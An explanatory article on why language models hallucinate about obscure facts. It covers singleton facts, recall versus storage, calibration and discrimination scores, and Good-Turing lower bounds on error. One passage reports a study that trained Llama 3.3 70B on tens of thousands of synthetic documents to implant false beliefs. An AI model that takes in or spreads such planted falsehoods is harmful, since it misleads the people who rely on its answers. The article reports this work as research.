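# How language models and their evaluators tell rare facts from one-off falsehoods

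## Why a rare truth and a one-off falsehood look alike

Large language models answer questions about obscure matters as fluently as questions about famous ones. Some of the obscure answers are true and based on a page or two of text, while others are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking three popular models in May 2025 for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. None of the models searched the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods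 in machine learning", and the year is 2001.

Any of these titles would suit a machine-learning theorist, and GPT-4o even had the right university and missed the year by one. A reader who saw only one of the answers would have little reason to doubt it. A reader who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong, but not which two, and would probably not guess that the third was wrong as well. Later models did no better on a similar question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025 what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. They got a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all wrong. (The name of the fund does not even fit the letters, so an attentive reader could have caught that one. A dissertation title offers no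 such check.)

Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, which here means a plausible false statement by a model. It can pass for knowledge partly because of how models learn. In pretraining, a developer has the model predict each next word in a vast body of text from the words before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually followed slightly more probable. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can later answer from those weights without looking anything up. The weights hold no entry for "Kalai, dissertation", and ordinarily no record of which page a statement came from or how many pages contained it. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and developers use this stage partly to make false answers rarer.

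### When repetition helps and when it misleads

People who cannot check a claim usually rely on consensus, the agreement of many independent sources. Independent writers seldom make the same mistake, so repetition is evidence that a claim is true. When one writer does make a mistake, the others contradict it. A model benefits from both effects automatically, because a wrong date on one page has little influence against the right date on a thousand others. As Kalai and colleagues note, large models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong.

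Repetition misleads when the sources are not independent, as when people pass a popular misconception on to one another. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested models on such cases with 817 questions across 38 categories. One question asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The questions were meant to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the text the model trained on. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues suggest that the larger model had learned its training text better,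 including the superstitions, though they allow that some questions may have led to false answers for other reasons, such as odd phrasing.

Those scores are out of date. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes TruthfulQA as saturated because its questions have entered training data, and also reports wrong answers in its key. Post-training has reduced this kind of error too. It could do so because misconceptions and their corrections are both well documented. Lin and colleagues could attach a supporting source to every question they wrote, and anyone who wants to know whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis can look it up.

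On obscure matters, neither an error nor its correction is likely to be repeated elsewhere. A private person's date of birth may appear in print once, in an obituary. Minutes of town meetings are full of statements that nobody repeats. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that tests of factual reliability have often focused on misconceptions or well-known facts, which may hide how badly models do where data are sparse. They prefer questions such as which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. They report that the leading models still hallucinate on simple questions with clear answers when they have no external tools.

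A rare fact is a true statement found in only one or a few documents. A one-off falsehood is a false statement made once and never repeated or contradicted. Counting sources cannot distinguish them, because both have about one source or none.

### Four ways to arrive at one answer

A one-off falsehood can start as an error in a published source. When that source becomes training text, the model learns the error the same way it learns anything else. Kalai and colleagues list this problem, known in computer science as "garbage in, garbage out", among the causes of hallucination. It resembles an imitative falsehood on a tiny scale, because if only one sentence in the corpus bears on a question, the model is likely to give the answer in that sentence, whether it is right or wrong.

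The falsehood can also start with the model, as a fabrication, which is a false statement with no source behind it. Better editing of the training text would not end fabrications. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes a model towards some errors even when every sentence in the corpus is true. Fabrications and source errors therefore call for different remedies. But a fabrication may become a source error if someone pastes it onto a web page and another model trains on that page.

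Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a retired schoolteacher whose death only one local newspaper reported. The table sorts the possible answers by whether the date is true and whether it appeared in the training data as the teacher's birthday.

| | Date in the training data | Date not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The obituary had the right date, and the model repeats it: a rare fact, recalled | The model never had a date for her and produces one that happens to be right: a lucky guess |
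| **False** | The obituary had a misprint, and the model repeats it: a source's one-off falsehood | The model never had a date for her and produces a wrong one: a fabrication |

In all four cells of the table, the reader sees a day and a month, usually stated in the same assured tone, and cannot tell which cell the answer belongs to. If the reader finds the same date in the obituary, the model is very unlikely to have made it up, because a guess would be unlikely to match the printed date. But the date could still be either correct or a misprint, since both would match the only source. The reader would need a second record, such as the register of births, to tell which it is. Finding the source therefore settles the column of the table but not the row. If the reader finds nothing, even the column is uncertain, because the newspaper may have taken the page down since the developer collected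 the text.

How often a blind guess turns out to be right depends on the question. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so a blind guess at the date almost never succeeds, while a blind guess at a yes-or-no question succeeds half the time. A tester who asks yes-or-no questions about obscure people will therefore credit a model with a lot of knowledge it doesn't have.

The dissertation answers look like fabrications, although the answers alone cannot rule out that a careless web page once carried one of those titles. They also show that a model can fabricate even when the truth was available to it. References have been a notorious source of hallucinations, even though, as Kalai and colleagues observe, academics publicise their work, so titles tend to appear on home pages, in curricula vitae and in other people's references. They suggest this happens because a neural network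 stores titles less well than a plain database would. If that is right, a wrong answer about a rare fact does not show that the fact was missing from the training data, since the model may have been trained on it and failed to retain it.

### Grounded is one standard, true is another

Researchers disagree about which cells of the table count as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues apply the term to the bottom row, the plausible falsehoods, whatever their source. Bang and colleagues argue that it should apply to the right-hand column. They define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is not consistent with the training data, and they want to keep this separate from factuality, which is correctness about the outside world. By their definition, the model that makes a lucky guess has hallucinated, but the model that copies the misprinted obituary has not, because part of its training data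 supports the answer.

The difference is large in practice. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked late in 2024 for the most recent Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer agrees with its training data but is false, because the Paris games have since taken place. They contrast this with a model that describes the "unique collections" of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Retraining the first model on newer data or letting it search would correct its error, but the second model needs to recognise that it has no information about the bookstore.

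In theoretical work, the two standards, truth and support in the training data, can coincide. Kalai and colleagues assume for their proofs that all the training text is true, so a false statement cannot have a basis in it. Real corpora contain errors, so the two can differ, and the difference is most troublesome for rare facts. Support in the training data is decent evidence of truth when a thousand pages bear on a question, but when only one page does, it shows only that one person wrote the claim down.

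The argument for the grounded standard is that it requires only what a model could deliver without outside help. A single uncontradicted sentence may contain no sign that its author made a mistake, and it seems unfair to hold the mistake against a model that learned the sentence correctly. Bang and colleagues add that the external standard of truth can be hard to define and is at times controversial. But someone who asks for a birthday wants the correct date, and a source for the wrong one doesn't help them. The grounded standard is also hard to apply because outsiders mostly cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore write their questions from Wikipedia and assume that the models were trained on it, an assumption that is reasonable for Wikipedia but would be much less safe for a local newspaper.

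### Doubt, and how to score it

A model can abstain from answering, for instance by replying "I don't know". Lin and colleagues counted abstention as truthful, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would have had a perfect score for truthfulness. They scored informativeness separately for that reason. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is correct, since a program that held a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But allowing a model to abstain does not ensure that it will. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

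To abstain when it should, a model needs a measure of confidence that is lower when its answer is wrong. Two properties of such a measure, calibration and discrimination, are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show with an example that a model can be calibrated without discriminating. If it reports 60% confidence in every answer and 60% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to believe.

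The usual score for discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The model that is always 60% sure scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

Suppose a second model also gets six out of ten answers right. Its confidence is 80% in five answers, four of which are right, and 40% in the other five, two of which are right. It is as well calibrated as the first model, but its confidence gives some information about which answers are right. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, the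 score is 17/24, or about 0.71. Yona and colleagues review published results on realistic factual questions and find that most values lie between 0.70 and 0.85, which is low enough that a model can avoid most of its errors only by withholding many correct answers too.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave every right answer 2% confidence and every wrong one 1% would have a perfect AUROC of 1.0 but be badly miscalibrated. Calibration describes a batch of answers. A user can learn from it that about six in ten answers of a certain kind are right, but not whether the one answer they got about a schoolteacher is among them.

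Both measures also require the tester to know which answers are right. For the schoolteacher, the tester would need the register of births. Even a model with excellent confidence scores could be wrong about the misprint, because it may be as confident in a firmly learned error as in a firmly learned fact. With a single source, the most we can reasonably hope for is a signal that separates the columns of the table, distinguishing something the model read from something it made up. Whether such a signal exists depends first on how much the weights retain from one reading.

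## What a model retains of a statement it has read once or a few times

Suppose the training text includes the schoolteacher's obituary. When training reaches the sentence with her birthday, the model has no earlier information about her, so it can do little better than spread its probability over all the days of the year. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which makes the printed date slightly more probable. Each later adjustment, made on other text, changes many of the same weights.

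The birthday in the obituary is a singleton, a fact that appears exactly once in the training data, so the model gets one chance to learn it in each pass through the data. If someone asks for the birthday a year later, a right answer depends on how much the model learned from that one adjustment, how much of that it retained, and whether it can recall the date when the question is worded differently from the obituary.

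### Accuracy rises with the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much repetition matters for the models of that time. For each trivia question, they counted the documents in a model's training text that mention both the question's subject and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

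Counting relevant documents overstates how many give the answer. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. A question with ten relevant documents may therefore have had only three or four that gave the answer. They also dropped every question for which they found no relevant document and grouped the rest into wide bands, the lowest running from one document to ten, so even the low end of their curve tells us little about facts that appear only once.

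Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, whatever the model has read. They found that human annotators who could see the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

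"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in its training data. Later results suggest that this estimate was too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

### Invented people and counted exposures

It is hard to know how often a fact appears in real training text, so several groups have trained small models on biographies of invented people, which lets them control the number exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) did this with populations of 10,000 to 10 million people and showed the model each fact 1,000 times. They call each presentation of a fact an exposure and distinguish it from a pass through the data. One pass over a web corpus may expose a model to the capital of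 France many thousands of times and to the teacher's birthday once.

After 1,000 exposures, their models learned the facts almost perfectly as long as they had at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of information. Specifying a day of the year takes about 8.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 365), so the teacher's birthday would take up about five parameters. A model with billions of parameters has room for that, although a web corpus contains so many such facts that together they could fill the space. The more obvious difficulty is that this capacity was measured after 1,000 exposures, far more than the single exposure considered here.

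Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how a model of 44 million parameters learned facts about invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birth date, a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the model with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so a memorised sentence would not help. Learning went through three phases. At first the model picked up general statistics, such as how common each university was. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of an ideal model that knew those statistics but nothing about any individual. It began to connect particular people with particular attributes only after this plateau.

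The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, so it lasted longer when each person appeared more rarely. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model may need several biographies of the same person before it has enough evidence that these attributes belong to individuals. They also found that during the plateau the model was building circuits that carry information from the person's name to the place where the model predicts the attribute. When they gave an untrained model the attention patterns of a trained one (which determine which earlier words influence a prediction), the plateau disappeared.

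How a model learns a rare fact about one person therefore depends partly on what it has read about other people. When Zucchet and colleagues made some individuals appear much more often than others, the plateau became shorter, presumably because the model could build its circuits on the common individuals and then use them for everyone. A large model's training data mentions many famous people often, so the model may well have working circuits by the time it reaches a local obituary. But after the plateau, the speed of learning depended mainly on how often the least common individuals appeared.

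In the same experiment, Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on people who were not in its training data. A well-calibrated model would fall back on the general statistics for them, giving each employer its usual share of the probability. Instead, as soon as the model started to learn facts about people in its training data, it also started to predict wrong attributes for unfamiliar people with too much confidence. Its confidence was still lower overall for unfamiliar people, so it gave some indication of which group a person belonged to. If the obituary has left no usable trace, the schoolteacher is in effect an unfamiliar person to the model.

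A model can also lose facts it has learned. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training on biographies of new people, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced how much the model eventually forgot but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a very simple network without attention showed the same behaviour. This suggests that new associations overwrite the old ones where the network stores them, while the circuits that retrieve associations stay intact.

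In ordinary pretraining the developer shuffles old and new material together, so the damage should be milder. Rare facts are probably still at a disadvantage, because later text keeps restoring the model's memory of Einstein's birthday but not of the teacher's. Zucchet and colleagues did not test this directly, because the people in their experiment kept reappearing in freshly worded biographies and no fact about them appeared only once.

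### Stored facts that a question fails to bring out

A model can get a rare fact wrong because its weights contain no trace of the fact, or because the question did not bring the trace out. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish them in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research and Technion study of 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

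They judged whether a model had stored a fact only from its outputs. In one test they gave the model the text of the Wikipedia article up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence. In another they replaced the unfinished sentence with a direct question. They did not let the model reason first, since it might then work out the answer from other facts. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right in either test.

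The standard for knowing a fact was stricter. The model had to answer four questions without the surrounding text, two in each direction. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To count as knowing this, a model had to say both where Oasis first played and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, with each question asked in two wordings.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. The paper's introduction gives the range for direct recall failures as 25–33%. Dickson (2026), in the VentureBeat article *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, reports the 26–34% as a share of the encoded facts instead. This makes little difference because the models encoded nearly all the facts. Describing the failure rate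 as "a third" reflects the top of the range.

For rare facts, the breakdown by popularity is more informative. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with the last row obtained by adding the reported gains from reasoning:

| | Least-visited pages | Most-visited pages |
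|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly or by reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model recalled about 60% of the rarer facts directly. It had failed to encode only 5% or 6% of the rarer facts. It could reproduce the others it missed in their original context, but not when asked. In smaller models, storage was the greater problem. Of the four models tested from Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23%. Nitay Calderon told Dickson that training a larger model or adding data does not help when the facts are already encoded.

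Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two easy tests, but as known only if it passes all four harder tests. A model that always gave the right venue for Oasis but could not name the band from the venue would be recorded as not knowing the fact. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% in reverse. Someone who asks only the easier question will therefore get the right answer more often than the headline figures imply. Reversing the question impaired recall but not recognition, since the models did no worse on reverse questions when given a multiple-choice list.

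A larger problem is that the "rare" facts are not very rare. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritize it in training, and they describe its facts as relatively prominent. Even a little-visited Wikipedia article probably gets more priority than the obituary, which is on one page of a newspaper's site. The 94.5% figure cannot be applied to singletons, and nobody seems to have a comparable figure for them.

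*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the knowledge that models show in their outputs with the knowledge that can be measured from their internal workings. The models consistently held more than they expressed. In an extreme case, a model had perfect knowledge of an answer by the internal measure but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts, which limits what repeated questioning can reveal. Calderon and colleagues offer a less mysterious explanation of such hidden knowledge. The model may readily produce the fact in a context like the one in which it learned it, in which case a better prompt would also have worked.

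### Recall through reasoning

Many current models can write out intermediate text, called reasoning or thinking, before they answer. This can help them recall even a fact such as a birthday, where there is nothing to work out. In models built for reasoning, Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded. This difference suggests that reasoning mostly retrieves facts the model has already encoded, though some of the recovery could be good guessing from related facts.

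Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning lets models recall answers to simple questions that were practically unreachable without it. One explanation is that by first writing down related facts, a model recreates some of the context in which it learned the answer. For instance, before answering where Oasis first played, it might write about the band's early days in Manchester.

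This works only if the related facts are right. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model made up facts in its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be a hallucination. Accuracy improved when they prioritized reasoning without made-up facts. For the schoolteacher, the helpful facts would be the school where she taught or her husband's name. These are as obscure as her birthday, so a model that tries to reason its way to the date may start by making up the school.

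Models are also not yet very good at reasoning in ways that help them recall facts. This reasoning need not be a logical argument, or even make sense to a human reader, as long as it helps the model recall the fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that the models do not reason their best by default when recalling facts. Training that rewards right answers to factual questions improved this reasoning. As developers get better at improving it, the share of facts that count as stored but that models can't recall may therefore shrink, even if the models store nothing more.

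### Whether a true date leaves a different trace from a misprint

Training treats a misprint like any other text. If a teacher was born on 12 March but a newspaper printed 21 March, training on the newspaper makes the model more likely to predict "21", because the objective is to predict the next word whether or not the statement is true. A model could still learn to treat true and false statements differently if its other training gave it a clue, either from how badly a statement fits with what else it has learned or from the kind of source in which the statement appears.

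Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the first kind of clue with mathematics problems. Small models trained on a corpus in which each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus the errors were random, and in another they all came from consistently applying a false rule. Krestnikov measured how each model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

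A model with 86 million parameters favored the correct solution 59% of the time against random errors, but 48.8% of the time against the consistent false rule. The second figure shows no preference once the slightly shorter length of the wrong solutions is taken into account. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in either version of this corpus. Larger models, of up to about 3 billion parameters, repeated the pattern on a similar corpus, with roughly 55–57% against random errors and 50% against the consistent rule.

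The more usual way to measure this is to compare the correct solution with a single wrong one, and by that method the same 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution 87% of the time. But random errors take many forms. A model with no preference would put half of its probability on the correct solution and scatter the other half over a dozen wrong ones, so the correct solution would beat any one of them. Krestnikov had originally argued that models prefer truth because a true system takes less information to describe than a false one, and withdrew the argument when two experiments designed to support it turned out to depend on this flaw. The remaining finding is that models give up some probability on errors they cannot predict and generally none on errors that follow a pattern. (One simple false rule in a different experiment did lose ground, and Krestnikov has no explanation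 for it.)

Krestnikov also tried text from Wikipedia. The models again showed no preference for the original over a version with consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". Random substitutions would have been closer to one-off errors in ordinary prose, but they allowed too many wrong versions to count, so that test cannot be conclusive.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model believe falsehoods. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Plausible claims took hold firmly. A model trained to believe that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 generally kept to this even when told that its training had included something false. Claims that contradicted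 basic science took hold less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

These results come from forty thousand documents, so they do not show the effect of a single false sentence, but they do show which kind of falsehood is harder to instill in a model. An inverse cube law conflicts with a great deal of other text, whereas Johnson's career choice affects little besides golf news and could easily have gone the other way.

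A birthday has even fewer connections. If the obituary says that the teacher died in 2019 aged 84, a birth year of 1953 cannot be right. But 12 March and 21 March fit equally well with everything else written about her. In Krestnikov's experiments, the correct solutions shared rules that carried over from one problem to the next, and random errors did not. No rule connects one person's birthday with another's, so the true date is as unpredictable as the misprint, and a model has no basis for even the modest preference that Krestnikov found.

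### What the source can and cannot indicate

The kind of source a claim comes from looks like a more promising signal, since it does not depend on the claim's content. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on two conflicting sets of biographies of 1,000 invented people, each set written in a different style, and checked which version the model gave a higher probability to. For birth dates, the model favoured newspaper style over novel style 80% of the time and over social media style 78% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled text over badly spelled text 75% of the time. These preferences were weaker when averaged over all five attributes, at about 60–64%. The birth date result also depended on how the test was worded. The preference for newspapers over novels fell to 57% when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel.

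Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features of a text go along with agreement from other texts. They tested this with invented newspapers. For some people, additional biographies supported one group of newspapers over another by nine to one. For the remaining people, each group's version appeared in a single biography, with no additional support for either. The model came to favour the versions of these people's biographies from the group that had majority support elsewhere. When the support was even, it had no preference. Giving novels the majority support reversed the usual preference for newspaper style.

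Consensus could help with a rare fact in this way. Although no other source confirms the teacher's birthday, many confirm what the same newspaper says about other matters. However, the model needed about ten passes through the data to develop the preference fully, so even the unsupported biographies were not strictly singletons.

In that experiment the two sources still contradicted each other. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing a statement that nothing contradicts. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements matching aliases to people, together with questions and answers about those people. One random string marked the statements that agreed with the answers, and another marked those that did not. They then trained the model on new statements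 with the same markers, but without any questions that could confirm or refute them. The model's later answers showed that it had absorbed the statements with the reliable marker more fully.

The effect was small but grew with model size. In one test, the model learned statements with a new marker better than those with the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why. The effect is also only on how much the model learns, and doesn't give it a warning to pass on to a user. A model that has learned little from an unreliable page may later lack an answer, and may then fabricate one.

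Repetition can also override a model's preference for credible sources, at least when the sources are in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources and found that the models preferred government bodies and newspapers to individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse this preference. A rare fact has no other copies, so a few reposts of a wrong birthday could outweigh the one newspaper that had it right. Schuster and colleagues did not test whether repetition in the training data has the same effect.

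This clue can't identify the misprint, because the misprint appears in the same newspaper as the correct obituaries, in the same style and with the same good spelling. Whatever trust the newspaper has earned therefore extends to the wrong date. If the model has retained neither date, it has no pattern from which to work one out. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for this situation from the share of singletons.

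## The statistical limit on telling unseen facts from plausible errors

A model that never read the schoolteacher's birthday can only guess it, and about one guess in 365 will be right. How often a model has to guess depends on how many people's birthdays are missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing birthdays directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share from the text, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

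### Estimating what is missing

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about 50 well-known people, and the other 200 are each about a different person who appears nowhere else in the corpus. What is the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone not already in the corpus?

We can estimate the chance that statement 1,001 will mention a new person by picking one of the first 1,000 at random and treating it as the last to arrive. That statement introduces a new person only if none of the other 999 mentions the same person, which makes it a singleton. Of the 1,000 statements, 200 are singletons, so the chance is 20%, and it should be about the same for statement 1,001. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the share of observations that are singletons to estimate the "missing mass", the total probability of everything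 not yet in the sample.

If person i is the subject of a random statement with probability p_i, the expected share of singletons among N statements is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1) over all people, and the expected missing mass is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^N. These differ by at most 1/N, but chance adds a larger error in any one sample. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues cite, which holds for any distribution, the singleton share is within about 19 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability for 1,000 independent statements, and within 0.6 points for a million.

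The singleton rate is the share of statements that are about people who appear only once. In the example it is 20% (200 of 1,000 statements), even though 80% of the people (200 of 250) appear once. A model that memorised all 1,000 statements would be right about all 250 people, including those 200. It would make errors only about people outside the 250, and the singleton rate estimates how often such people will come up. A model could therefore, in principle, always be right about a teacher with one obituary. If it gets her birthday wrong, the cause is poor storage or recall.

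### A minimum error rate for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. They consider "factoids", plausible and arbitrary pieces of information that may be true or false. One of their examples is a sentence reporting that a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, with the name of the restaurant and her reason for choosing it. Each training document contains at most one factoid, all the factoids in the training data are true, and the model writes freely, without a prompt. In its simplest form, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

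hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The singleton rate is the Good-Turing estimate from above (Kalai and Vempala call singletons "monofacts").

To measure miscalibration, one groups statements by how likely the model is to produce them, then compares each group's share of the model's output with its share of real text. A model is calibrated in this sense if the shares match, regardless of how confident it claims to be.

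The third term is small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as in the sandwich example, where almost every combination of person, food, place, day and reason is false. The last term allows for sampling error. With a million training documents (n), it is 0.7 percentage points.

If the singleton rate is 20%, about 20% of future text from the same source will state facts missing from the training data. At least roughly 20% of a calibrated model's output must then be statements it has not seen. Few unseen statements are true, and Kalai and Vempala assume that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely than another. Nearly all of that share is therefore false, which gives the bound. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that any model that gives probability to unseen statements hallucinates with high probability. As a special case, this implies that hallucination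 occurs in Kalai and Vempala's setting.

The bound is only a minimum error rate. A model that produced every plausible statement equally often would be perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. But nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general, because Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the bound. The algorithm memorises the training facts and spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over everything else.

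For plain birthdays, this version of the bound is useless at 99% certainty. Each right date has 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, far more than the singleton rate of 0.20. The 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues removes this weakness.

### Arbitrary and systematic facts

The bound assumes that no unseen statement is more likely than another, so it applies only to arbitrary facts, which a reader cannot work out from other facts. Systematic facts follow from rules. A model may never have read that 572 is less than 120,523, but it can learn how to compare numbers, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for it to hallucinate about such facts. Many facts fall between arbitrary and systematic. If Alexa Wilkins ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn her habit and would have less need to guess.

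The bound applies to each type of fact separately. In Kalai and Vempala's hypothetical example, if half of all posts about people's lunches were singletons, a calibrated model would make up about half of what it wrote about lunches. References such as dissertation titles usually appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low. The bound therefore does not explain why models invent them.

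A larger corpus does not necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets a constant fraction of entities appear exactly once, however large the dataset grows. Still, the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of statements rather than entities, so it can fall as a corpus grows even if new singletons continue to appear.

### Writing a valid answer and recognising one

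Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". To do this, they compared producing answers with an easier task, "Is-It-Valid", in which the test-taker judges whether each statement is valid. Half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random from all the plausible errors.

Any language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If |E| is the number of possible errors, the rule is to classify a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The model's rate of error when it writes (err) then depends on its rate of error on the test (err_iiv):

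err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a simpler measure of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately:

- **The model accepts an error.** Each particular error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model accepts it only if it would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, so the mistake is at least twice as large in the model's writing as on the test.
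- **The model rejects valid statements.** Suppose these make up a share b of real text, and so b/2 of the test. The model must then give about b of its own output, to within δ, to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

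For birthdays, there are 364 possible errors per person, so the threshold is 1/364. Suppose a model has memorised the 1,000 statements in the example. About 80% of the questions concern people in its training data, and it classifies all the statements about them correctly. For the other 20%, it has no information and gives each day a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold, so it rejects every date, including the right one. Valid statements make up half the test, so err_iiv is 10% overall. Since δ is zero here, the bound is 2 × 10% − 1/364, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.9%. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, the deduction doubles to 2/364 and the bound falls to about 19.5%.

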